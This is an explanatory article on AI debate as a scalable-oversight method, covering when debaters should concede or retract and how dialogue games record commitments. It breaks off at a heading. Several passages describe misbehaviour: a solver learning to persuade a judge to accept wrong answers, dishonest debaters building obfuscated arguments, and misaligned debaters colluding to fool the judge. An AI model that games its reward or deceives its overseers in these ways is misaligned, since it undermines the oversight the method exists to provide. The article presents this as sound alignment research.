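# Concession rules and commitment tracking in AI debate

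## AI debate and the problem of when to give way

AI debate is a method for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. Developers can use the verdict as a reward for training the debaters or as a check on an answer one of them gave. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

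A debater will eventually face a correct objection. It can concede the point, deny it, or change its claim, and each choice gives the judge different evidence. Very few experiments directly compare rules for how debaters should respond, so researchers have inferred most of what they know about this from studies with other aims.

### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. A model trains by self-play, arguing against a copy of itself, and each verdict pushes it towards the kind of play that won, much as the program AlphaZero learned to play Go.

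Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat, and that the cat's green eye is at the centre of a certain small rectangle. Bob is arguing that it shows a dog and cannot admit that the green is the cat's eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to lie again to defend his claim, and the dispute narrows until Alice can settle it by revealing a single pixel. OpenAI staff played this game informally. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, the honest player tended to win even though the staff usually limited the judge's questions to give the liar a chance.

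If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that truth-telling wins at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. They call the claim itself an empirical matter. Their one formal experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar each declared a digit in advance and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The experiment involved no language, so it supports the general idea of adversarial evidence but leaves open the claim about arguments in words.

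The proposal also lets each debater choose its own answer, even the same one as its opponent, so nobody is forced to lie. Many later experiments drop this principle. Experimenters usually assign the sides, as Irving and colleagues did with their digits, because they want to know whether honesty beats a determined liar. *Open* debate, where a debater picks its side, is rarer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared it with open consultancy, in which one model picks an answer and argues for it unopposed. When the model had picked the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing if an opponent argued back. Assigning sides matters for concession because a debater assigned a false answer cannot admit the decisive objection without forfeiting the game, a position it could have avoided if it had been free to choose.

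Even so, the 2018 game leaves little room for giving way. In its running example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that this is unnatural, because people in a discussion learn from each other, but they say they care about the end point of training, where both debaters already use the best arguments available. Actual models have not reached that point. They open with arguments that turn out to have holes, and a rule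 designed for perfect players gives them no guidance about what to do next.

### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent proposes solutions for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions in NP, the class where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to verify. With two debaters who play perfectly over polynomially many turns, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

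In symbols, a debate of two moves answers "yes" when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when Alice has some statement x such that the judge H accepts her answer to the question q whatever Bob replies as y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and PSPACE consists of the questions that one can write in this form with polynomially many turns.

The full case for an answer may be a tree of points and counterpoints far too large for the judge to read. The debaters search the tree, and the judge reads only one path through it. If Alice's answer is right, she has a good reply wherever Bob takes the argument. If it is wrong, Bob can find a path where she runs out of good replies. So if both debaters play perfectly, the judge can tell from the end of that one path whether the answer is right.

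Irving and colleagues work this through for counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion. The judge can test one number for primality but cannot test them all. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false as well, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests it. If Bob has picked a false count each time, Alice's claim about that number is false, and the judge has found the error with some subtraction and one primality test.

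The procedure works only because Alice cannot change her earlier figures. If she could revise her total after Bob had picked a half, he would never catch her in an error. The same holds for a more recent result in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). There, Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one step that does not follow, and the judge inspects that step alone. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Both proofs therefore rely on a rule against retracting claims, though neither discusses it as a rule.

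No one has proved that the judge alone cannot solve every problem in PSPACE. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and Quanta Magazine (2025) calls the relationship between the two classes one of the field's central questions. It is also unproven whether P and NP differ. In a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that he believes they do, but expects no proof in his lifetime, by human or machine.

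A more practical difficulty is that the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe how, without it, a dishonest debater can produce, with little computation, an obfuscated argument, which is flawed but so large that neither side can find the flaw. Their own protocol makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, but it covers only questions that break into parts in a stable way, so that a small error in one part does not overturn the overall answer.

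### Training debates and discussion panels

Researchers use "debate" for practices in which conceding has different consequences. In the 2018 proposal, debate is a training procedure. Once the debaters have learned from it, a user can accept the opening answer and skip the argument.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model in this way both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker, fixed model judged each exchange by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. When the solver trained without a critic, it soon learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The experiment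 did not vary any rule on concession, so it offers only indirect evidence on the subject. However, its reward scheme conflicted with one version of the critic's prompt, which asked the critic to confirm correct solutions even though every vote for a correct solution lowered its reward.

Other judged debates involve no training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned a true statement to one copy of a model and a false statement to another, then asked judges for their opinion before and after reading the debate. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some got worse. Such studies measure how well judges evaluate a debate, but they cannot show how debaters would learn to handle concessions if their rewards depended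 on the verdict.

In a panel, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own to produce the panel's final answer. *MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes this practice from adversarial, judged debate and does not claim that its models persuade one another. It also uses reinforcement learning to train the models that revise, so training is not what distinguishes panels from judged debate. The difference is in the stakes, because giving way to a better answer helps the panel but helps the opponent in a zero-sum debate. Much of the evidence on when language models concede comes from panels, and applying it to judged debate requires accounting for this difference.

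Some formats fall in between. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models settle their disagreements step by step for a judge to verify. Compared with adversarial debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but hurt two stronger tiers by 3.7% and 2.8%. The format changes the models' goal as well as their freedom to agree, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence about concession rules.

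### Commitment, concession and retraction

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a new drug shortens hospital stays. Alice says, "Yes. A trial that assigned patients at random found that stays were two days shorter with the drug." Bob objects, "Doctors chose who got the drug." Alice replies, "I accept that doctors chose, and I withdraw 'at random'. But the drug still works, because they gave it to the sickest patients."

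A *commitment* is a statement that a debater is on record as accepting, whether or not the debater believes it. In her first line, Alice commits to three statements: that the drug shortens stays, that the trial found a difference of two days, and that chance decided who got the drug. In her reply, she makes a *concession* by accepting a claim that her opponent put to her, and a *retraction* by withdrawing one of her own commitments.

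The two moves often come together but need not. Alice could have accepted Bob's point and kept "at random", which would have put a contradiction on her record (called her *commitment store* in formal dialogue games). She could also have dropped "at random" without granting anything about the doctors. Or she could have made a *challenge* by refusing the objection. They would then have argued over how the trial assigned its patients, and the judge would have decided that point.

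The definition covers only what a debater says in public because a model's stated agreement is a poor guide to its position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had panels of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the panel, models reported strong agreement with the argument before them in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Yet each model's first and last answers were the same in over 90% of cases, so "I agree" may reflect an instruction about tone more than a change of mind. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study cannot show whether any agreement was deserved.

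### What a concession tells the judge

Suppose the judge cannot tell whether Bob's objection is valid. Alice's response is then a piece of evidence, and the weight of a concession is the ratio

P(concede | objection valid) ÷ P(concede | objection invalid).

A ratio of 8 means a concession multiplies the odds in favour of the objection by eight. At a ratio of 1, the judge learns nothing from the concession.

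A debater can spoil this evidence in two opposite ways. *Premature concession* is giving way to an objection for reasons other than its merit, such as the opponent's confidence or persistence. *Entrenchment* is holding or hardening a position regardless of the opponent's arguments. The table compares three invented debaters, assuming that half of all objections are valid.

| Debater | Concedes valid objections | Concedes invalid objections | Ratio | Chance the objection is valid after a concession | Chance the objection is valid after a refusal | Bits learned per objection |
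|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 18% | 0.40 |
| Pliant | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Stubborn | 2% | 1% | 2 | 67% | 50% | 0.001 |

The last column is the mutual information between the response and the objection's validity. One bit would mean that the response always gave the right answer away. If a debater concedes valid objections at rate a and invalid ones at rate b, the judge learns on average

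H((a + b)/2) − ½[H(a) + H(b)] bits,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. For the discerning debater, H(0.45) is about 0.99, and the average of H(0.8) and H(0.1) is about 0.60, which leaves 0.40.

The stubborn debater has a higher ratio than the pliant one, 2 against 1.5, but gives the judge far less information. It concedes only three objections in every 200, so the judge almost always sees a refusal and learns almost nothing from it. The pliant debater's refusals are informative, but it refuses only one objection in four, and its concessions barely change the odds.

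Both failures deprive the judge of information about which objections were good. A debater that conceded everything or nothing would supply zero bits, because its response would not depend on the objection. An instruction to concede less may therefore not help. If it turns the pliant debater into the stubborn one, the judge gets about a seventieth as much information.

These figures assume that the judge knows each debater's habits, so they overstate how well a judge would do without that knowledge. A judge who mistook the pliant debater for the discerning one would be 89% confident in an objection that warranted only 60% confidence. The figures also leave out the arguments a debater gives for its response. A stubborn debater's refusal to concede may be no evidence against the objection, but the debater may still give good reasons for refusing. People disagree about the right rule partly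 because they disagree about how much a judge can do with those reasons.

There are four main views on when AI debaters should give way. The first is that they should never concede, so that the judge hears the strongest case for each side and does all the weighing. The second is that they should concede their weak points and argue over the rest, so that the judge can focus on the claims that decide the question. The third is that they should be held to whatever they have said, because a liar who cannot revise a story is easier to catch. One way to do this is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions an earlier copy of the debater that has not seen what came later. The fourth is that they should be free to change their minds without penalty, because a penalty gives an honest debater a reason to keep defending a mistake.

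## How dialogue games keep a record of commitments

Any rule on conceding or retracting needs an agreed record of what each debater has said. Since 1970, philosophers have worked out ways to keep one by designing *dialogue games*, which are sets of rules for a conversation. The rules fix which moves a speaker may make at each point, how each move changes the speakers' commitments and, in some games, who wins. The designers had people and simple software agents in mind, so any implications for AI debate are inferences. But they gave exact answers to questions that the 2018 debate proposal left open, such as whether a debater may contradict itself until someone objects.

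### Commitment without belief

The philosopher Charles Hamblin set out the idea of a commitment store in *Fallacies* (1970) to explain errors of argument that formal logic misses. A classic example is the loaded question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" As Walton notes in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993), this question can be reasonable if the respondent has already admitted to cheating, but is unfair otherwise. A critic therefore has to check what the respondent said earlier. The respondent's beliefs do not settle the matter, because someone who cheated but has not admitted it can still object to the question.

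Hamblin's solution was to add rules about the conversation to the rules of logic. According to course notes on the book from McMaster University, some of his rules govern what a speaker may say next, given what came before, and others update a store of each speaker's commitments. He described three such games: one from the medieval practice of formal disputation, one from the questioning in Plato's early dialogues, and one of his own in which speakers ask for and give reasons.

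Beliefs play no part in these games. Jim Mackenzie, a philosopher who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, links this choice to Karl Popper, who had taught Hamblin, and to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom Hamblin admired. Neither thought that philosophy should rest on belief. In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011), Mackenzie adds that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed". A player can accept a claim that he believes is false. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, a review of the field, gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty.

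Separating commitments from beliefs also suits AI debate, because a judge can check a commitment against the transcript but would have to look inside the model to check a belief. Some later games do refer to beliefs. In a family of games from researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool, a "confident" agent may assert anything it can argue for from its private information, while a "thoughtful" agent may assert a claim only if its argument holds up against the counterarguments it knows. The rule for thoughtful agents is attractive because it would forbid debaters to assert what they had good grounds to reject, but a judge who sees only the transcript could not enforce it.

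In a 1971 paper, "Mathematical Models of Dialogue", Hamblin treated a dialogue game as a set of rules that pick out the legal dialogues from all possible ones. Mackenzie explains that if one speaker asks, "Is it the case that p?", the dialogue stays legal only if the other speaker goes next and says "p", "It is not the case that p" or "I'm not sure that p". Anyone can check this by reading the transcript, without knowing anything about the speakers.

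Commitments also limit what a speaker may say about their logical consequences. Suppose a speaker has accepted both "Every human is mortal" and "Socrates is human". The speaker may not then deny that Socrates is mortal, or ask for reasons to accept it, and must agree if asked. The only way to avoid this is to withdraw one of the two statements. An opponent can therefore use a debater's commitments to make the debater either accept an unwelcome conclusion or retract a statement.

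Walton points out that a player in Hamblin's game could answer every question with "No commitment", because the game's purpose was to exchange information and it had no winner. Walton's own games deter this by giving each player a hidden set of commitments alongside the public one. If a player disowns a statement in the hidden set, the statement moves at once to the public set, where the opponent can use it as a premise. Nobody has a list of a language model's hidden commitments, so in AI debate the judge would have to decide how much an evasive answer should count against a debater.

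### Mackenzie's rules for challenges and contradictions

Mackenzie's 1979 paper "Question-Begging in Non-Cumulative Systems" presents a dialogue game whose rules Prakken describes in detail. Both players have the same rights. They can make claims, challenge them, ask questions, retract, and demand that the other player resolve an inconsistency.

A claim goes into both players' stores. If Alice claims that chance decided which patients got the drug, Bob shares that commitment until he challenges it. Mackenzie wanted the game to reflect the principle that silence implies consent. Likewise, if Alice supports one claim with another, both players become committed to the reason implying the conclusion.

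When a player challenges a claim, the claim goes into the defender's store and the challenge goes into the challenger's. The defender may not put the claim forward again while the challenge stands, which blocks circular arguments even if nobody recognises them as circular. Suppose Alice says that the drug works, Bob asks why, and Alice answers that patients recovered faster. If Bob challenges that answer too, Alice cannot reply that the drug works, because Bob's challenge to that claim is still in his store.

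It is harder to say what a challenge should do to the challenger's own commitments. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) sets out some of the rules of DL3, a later game that builds on Mackenzie's. In DL3, a player who challenges a claim loses any commitment to it, on the reasoning that someone who had no problem with the claim should not have challenged it. But as the paper notes, the challenger may accept the claim and only want to know whether the opponent has other reasons for it. In AI debate, a rule like this could lead the record to treat Bob's "How do you know?" as a rejection of Alice's claim, and the judge would then see a dispute where there might be none.

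In these games, a player's store of commitments need not be consistent, and it need not contain everything that follows from those commitments. An inconsistency matters only when the opponent notices it and demands a resolution. The player must then retract one of the conflicting statements. Similarly, if a player challenges a claim that their own commitments imply, the opponent can demand that they either accept the claim or retract one of the commitments that imply it.

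Mackenzie limited these demands to *immediate* consequences. From p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", the statement q follows immediately but r does not. Players therefore do not have to answer for distant consequences that neither of them has seen. An opponent who wants to reach r must first get q on the record and then take the next step. A long chain takes many moves, which would matter in a debate with a word limit. It would matter even more against an obfuscated argument, because the opponent would not know which chain to follow.

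A game that Prakken published in 2000 has a stricter rule than Mackenzie's, requiring every move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent. Under this rule, Alice cannot accept that doctors chose who got the drug unless she withdraws her claim that chance decided. Mackenzie's rule lets her accept this and keep her claim, and the contradiction stays on her record until Bob demands that she resolve it.

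The strict rule seems safer for the judge because it would stop a debater from taking both sides of a question, but someone has to enforce it. In ordinary language, it is often debatable whether two statements conflict. For example, people could disagree about whether a trial was random if doctors could overrule the assignment for a few patients, and a referee who ruled on that would be deciding part of the debate. Mackenzie's rule leaves the accusation to Bob, who has a reason to make it, and the answer to Alice, who can explain why there is no conflict.

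Mackenzie did not say how a dialogue ends or who wins, and his rules do little to keep players on the subject. Prakken gives an example of a legal dialogue in which one player makes a claim, the other makes an unrelated one, and the first asks about a third matter and then retracts a statement about a fourth.

### Prakken's six moves

Prakken's 2006 review collected the rules that most later games share. The games are about *persuasion*, in which a proponent defends a main claim and an opponent doubts or denies it. In the table, φ stands for any statement, S for a set of reasons, and ψ for one of those reasons.

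| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | Asserts φ | why φ; claim not-φ; concede φ | Adds φ |
| why φ | Challenges φ and asks for reasons | φ since S; retract φ | None |
| concede φ | Accepts φ | None | Adds φ |
| retract φ | Withdraws φ, or declares no commitment to it | None | Removes φ if it is there |
| φ since S | Gives S as reasons for φ | why ψ; concede ψ | Adds at least the reasons in S |
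| question φ | Asks for the other player's opinion on φ | claim φ; claim not-φ; retract φ | None |

To state the effects exactly, let C(d) be the speaker's store after a dialogue d, and let m be the speaker's next move. Then

- for claim φ and concede φ, C(d, m) = C(d) ∪ {φ};
- for retract φ, C(d, m) = C(d) − {φ};
- for φ since S, C(d, m) ⊇ C(d) ∪ S.

The last line has ⊇ ("contains at least") instead of an equals sign because some games also add the conclusion φ, and others add the statement that S implies φ. In every game, the new store depends only on the old store and the latest move, so anyone with a list of the moves can rebuild both stores.

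These moves change only the speaker's commitment store. Bob does not become committed to one of Alice's claims by ignoring it, although he would in Mackenzie's game. Concessions and retractions have no replies, so the players treat the point as settled and move on.

The rules put conceded and asserted statements in the same store, although they may deserve different treatment. If Bob grants Alice's figure for the length of hospital stays, it would be odd to let her demand that he prove it. A 1995 game by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe therefore keeps concessions apart from assertions, and players have to defend only their assertions. The game also has separate moves for retracting each kind.

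In what Prakken calls *pure persuasion*, the commitments alone decide the outcome, so no judge is needed. The proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it.

### A dialogue with both stores

Suppose Alice and Bob argue about the drug under these rules. Four statements come up:

- *shorter*: the drug shortens hospital stays;
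- *gap*: in the trial, patients on the drug went home two days sooner;
- *chance*: chance decided who got the drug;
- *sickest*: doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients.

A player may make more than one move in a turn and may go back to an earlier point.

| | Move | Alice's store | Bob's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice claims *shorter* | shorter | empty |
| 2 | Bob asks why *shorter* | shorter | empty |
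| 3 | Alice argues *shorter* since *gap* and *chance* | shorter, gap, chance | empty |
| 4 | Bob concedes *gap* | shorter, gap, chance | gap |
| 5 | Bob asks why *chance* | shorter, gap, chance | gap |
| 6 | Alice retracts *chance* | shorter, gap | gap |
| 7 | Alice argues *shorter* since *gap* and *sickest* | shorter, gap, sickest | gap |
| 8 | Bob concedes *shorter* | shorter, gap, sickest | gap, shorter |

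Alice wins at move 8 because Bob has conceded her main claim. Her retraction at move 6 removed one of her reasons but left the main claim in place. Her new reason is arguably good, because if the sickest patients got the drug and still went home sooner, the drug probably did more than the two-day gap suggests. If she had retracted *shorter* at move 7 instead, Bob would have won.

When Bob first raised this objection, he said that doctors had chosen who got the drug. Under the table of replies, he cannot attack a reason with a claim of his own, so here he asks Alice to defend *chance*, and she cannot. Some games allow counterarguments at this point, which is probably better for AI debate because a judge learns more from "doctors chose" than from "why do you say it was chance?"

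The final stores hold no trace of *chance*, so a judge who read only the last row would not know that Alice had once said the trial was random and then dropped the claim under questioning. Her retraction is evidence about how carefully she makes claims. A judge therefore needs both the stores, which show where the debaters now stand, and the list of moves, which shows how they got there. DL3 partly combines the two. According to *Dialethic Dialogue*, DL3's stores hold challenges and the reasons given for claims, and keep the order in which the players spoke.

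Nor do the stores distinguish a premature concession from a deserved one, because the entry is the same in both cases.

### What changes when a judge decides

Prakken distinguishes pure persuasion from *conflict resolution*, in which the outcome does not depend wholly on the players' commitments. His example is a trial, where a court can convict a suspect who never confesses. AI debate is also conflict resolution, because the judge can rule against a debater who concedes nothing or in favor of one who concedes several points.

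That power is useful because pure persuasion rewards stubbornness. A proponent loses only by retracting the main claim and an opponent only by conceding it, so if both hold out, neither wins, however good one side's arguments were.

Prakken's own games deal with part of this problem by calculating who is ahead after every move. Each move either attacks an earlier one or surrenders to it. A move is *in* if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is *out*, so a move that nobody has attacked is in. A move is *out* if some attack on it is in. The proponent is ahead whenever the opening claim is in.

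In the dialogue above, Bob is ahead after move 5. His challenge to *chance* is unanswered, so it is in and Alice's first argument is out. His original "why" is therefore in, and her opening claim is out. Her retraction at move 6 does not help her, but her second argument, at move 7, puts her ahead because it answers the original "why" in a new way. Bob later concedes, but he would also lose if he said nothing after move 7.

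But a stubborn Bob can keep the game going by asking "why *gap*?", then asking for reasons for whatever Alice offers in support, and so on without end. Prakken calls this filibustering and mentions two remedies. The players can agree in advance on a body of facts that neither may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that the player who challenged a claim has to argue against it. A judge in an AI debate could also reverse the burden, but might place it on the wrong side if they did not understand the subject.

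The closest of these games to AI debate may be the Pleadings Game, which Thomas Gordon designed in the 1990s to model the stage before a civil trial. The game identifies what the court needs to decide. When one party concedes a claim, that claim is added to a body of shared assumptions. The players end with a list of the claims they still dispute. If the list is empty, the shared assumptions determine the winner, and otherwise the court decides. A concession in this game narrows the judge's task without ending the dispute, whereas in pure persuasion the players use concessions to keep score.

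Strict rules about replies can exclude useful questions, such as those that prepare the ground in a cross-examination. Prakken imagines a witness who says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday. The witness says yes to both, and only then does the prosecutor ask whether students aren't all away in the summer. The first two questions do not attack anything the witness has said, so a game that allows only attacks and surrenders would exclude them. Looser games such as Mackenzie's allow them, but also allow pointless questions.

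### Language models as record-keepers

Updating a commitment store takes only a few lines of code once someone has identified the moves. The hard part is identifying the moves in ordinary prose. When Alice says, "Fair enough, though the drug still works," a record-keeper has to decide what she has conceded, if anything.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, used language models to track commitments. Their platform, PERSUASIO, implements a version of Prakken's game for free-text debates. One call to a model labels each sentence as one of the six moves, using the two previous turns as context, and further calls update the speaker's commitment store. To avoid duplicates, a model checks whether the store already contains the new statement or one with a similar meaning. The debate ends when a participant concedes the opponent's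 opening claim or retracts their own. PERSUASIO records a draw after 40 turns without a winner, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part.

The debaters were 13 computer science students and three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium: the model alone, a team of specialised agents, and a team that could also look up political arguments. They held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, 144 of them between models. Robinson and colleagues then ranked the 22 debaters once by the formal results and once by crowdworkers' judgments. The crowdworkers made 9,702 comparisons between short excerpts, choosing the one in which a given speaker was more persuasive.

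All nine model set-ups ranked above every human for persuasiveness. In the formal results, a human came first, and the GPT-4o team with access to political arguments fell from first place to thirteenth. Robinson and colleagues write that humans took six of the top ten places, although their printed ranking shows five. They conclude that models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically.

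That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The models still did better on average in the formal ranking, with a mean place of 8th against about 14th for the humans, and humans took all of the bottom eight places. Robinson and colleagues also did not test whether the difference between the rankings could be due to chance. More importantly, the formal result does not measure logic, because a debater loses only by conceding the opponent's main claim or retracting its own, regardless of whether anyone's arguments were sound.

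The main weakness, which Robinson and colleagues acknowledge, is that each model decides for itself whether it has made a concession or retraction that loses the debate. Some models may concede too readily and others may refuse to concede at all. Either habit would distort the results, and the rule favors stubborn debaters. The prompt that teams of agents used to choose what to say may have added to the problem, because it ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. A neutral model could do the scoring instead, and Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing its verdicts with the debaters' own.

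### How accurate is the record?

Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling step on 60 sentences, with ten or fewer of each move. The three models had macro-F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 balances missed moves against false alarms and averages the result over the six types of move. The models' micro-F1 scores were 0.65 to 0.67. When each sentence gets exactly one label, micro-F1 equals the share of correct labels, so the models mislabelled about one sentence in three.

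Many of these errors were confusions between *why* and *question*. Confusing the two doesn't affect the commitment stores, because neither move changes a store, but a debater must answer a *why* challenge with reasons and a *question* with only an opinion. With both types removed from the test, GPT-4o scored between 0.74 and 0.76 on the remaining four moves, all of which change a store.

Some mistakes among those four are also fairly harmless. If the labeller mistakes a reason for a new claim, the statement still enters the speaker's store. A mistake about a concession or retraction is more serious, because it can leave a debater answerable for a statement it has withdrawn, or end the debate early. If a model labels "I accept that some patients recovered without the drug" as a concession of the opponent's main claim, the debater would lose for making an honest qualification.

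The check for duplicates could also discard a speaker's attempt to narrow a claim. Suppose Alice first says that the drug shortens hospital stays and later says that it shortens them for patients under 60. A model could reasonably call the two statements similar, and PERSUASIO would then discard the second and keep the broader claim. Bob could hold Alice to that broader claim even though she had tried to narrow it. The accuracy test covered the labels but not the commitment stores, so it does not show how often this happens.

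Errors also carry over from turn to turn, because each update starts from the store the previous update produced. A labeller that labelled 95% of sentences correctly would have only a 13% chance of getting through 40 sentences without a mistake, if its mistakes were independent. The models in the experiment are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a record that binds the debaters needs to be much more accurate than one that only helps the judge follow the argument.

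A simpler remedy would be to have the debaters declare their moves. Alice could write her argument in ordinary prose and attach a line stating that she retracts *chance* and keeps *shorter*. A program could then update the stores without interpreting anything, and Bob could object if her prose did not match her declaration. Alice could still word her commitments vaguely, but she would be responsible for the wording instead of the labeller.

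### Whether models understand the commitments they make

A model might label moves correctly and still miss how those moves change a speaker's position. Robinson and colleagues name a 2025 study by Adrian de Wynter and Tangming Yuan, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, as the closest to their own. De Wynter and Yuan had people debate with models in a formal dialogue game, and separately tested how well models understood the structure and context of a dialogue. The models could sustain a persuasive debate but did not show that they understood its structure.

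Commitments are harder to track in courtroom questioning, because witnesses choose them with care. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) collects 3,325 question-answer pairs from three American trials, including O.J. Simpson's. In one exchange, a prosecutor asks an expert witness how many states and how many courts have refused to accept him as an expert. The witness replies that no state ever has. He mentions a case in which a court rejected a line of testimony related to his own only after the prosecutor asks again about courts. A good record-keeper would have noticed that his first answer committed him to nothing about courts.

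Human annotators assessed how much answers like these helped or harmed the witness's side, and Zheng and colleagues compared the annotators' judgements with those of a range of language models. They found that the models generally had a limited grasp of strategic language. In one case, a lawyer asked a flight attendant whether she had falsified an incident report, and she answered that a colleague had once corrected one. GPT-4o noticed that she had dodged the question and concluded that the answer hurt her. Zheng and colleagues judged that it helped her, at least for the moment, because it implied a denial without stating one and so gave her opponent little to contradict.

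Larger models came closer to the human judgements, especially on what a speaker had gained. Models with extra training in reasoning often did worse, especially on what a speaker had lost. They tended to mistake an attempt at damage control for the overall effect of an answer, and they struggled with speakers who contradicted themselves.

The study did not ask models to keep commitment stores or to debate, so we can only infer what it means for AI debate. But the models' difficulty with contradictions is a concern for any protocol that follows Mackenzie's rule, which leaves an inconsistency on the record until the opponent demands a resolution. If the opposing model misses the inconsistency, a weaker judge may well miss it too.

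## The case for debaters who never concede

The simplest rule about concession is to forbid it. Each debater argues its side as well as it can until the debate ends, and then the judge decides. This would spare the record-keeper its hardest task, which is deciding whether a remark such as "fair enough" counts as a concession.

A debater who wrongly concedes can keep the judge from hearing evidence for a true claim. Suppose Alice correctly says that patients in a drug trial were assigned to treatment at random. Bob insists that doctors chose who got the drug, and he sounds so sure that Alice gives in. The judge never hears about the trial's published plan, which explains how a computer assigned the patients. If Alice had instead kept defending a false claim, the judge could have rejected her argument after hearing it.

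Alice's concession also takes a decision away from the judge, who cannot see why she conceded. This is riskier when the debaters are copies of one model, as they often are, because copies tend to share mistakes. If both wrongly believe that doctors chose, a concession makes one model's error look like agreement between two experts.

In a 2026 post about their training experiment, Kenton and colleagues write that even in theory, a debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. Misaligned debaters could instead collude to fool the judge, most easily by having one accept the other's wrong answer. A ban on conceding prevents this, although a debater could still lose on purpose by arguing badly.

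### The critic as a defence attorney

Kenton and colleagues call the solver in that experiment Alice and the critic Bob. They compare Bob to "a highly motivated defense attorney", although his job is more like a prosecutor's because he attacks Alice's solution. He should make the strongest case he can against the solution, whether or not it is correct.

Proponents accept that Bob may lie. Users see only Alice's first response, so Bob matters only through his effect on her reward. If her solution has to survive the strongest available attack, she has a reason to make it correct and easy to check.

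Whether this works depends on how the judge responds to the lies. Without a critic, for example, a correct solution might win Alice all eight of the judge's votes, and a persuasive wrong one might win seven. Suppose Bob's lies then take two votes from the correct solution, and his valid criticism takes five from the wrong one. The correct solution now wins six votes and the wrong one two, so Alice has a much stronger incentive to be right, even though Bob lied. But if his lies took six votes from the correct solution, both solutions would end up with two, and Alice would get the same reward for either.

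The argument also depends on discarding Bob's criticism. If a user relied on the debate to decide whether to trust an answer, a successful lie about a correct answer would lead the user to reject it.

Real lawyers have less freedom than Bob. They may defend a client they believe is guilty, but professional rules forbid them to knowingly make false statements to a court. A critic could follow a similar rule, and one of the prompts Kenton and colleagues wrote for Bob comes close. Under that prompt, if Bob can't find an error, he should point the judge to the part that most needs checking rather than suggest that the solution is correct, because he may have missed something. This lets him avoid conceding without inventing a flaw, although in training he learned to nitpick regardless of which prompt he was given.

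### Prompts that forbid conceding

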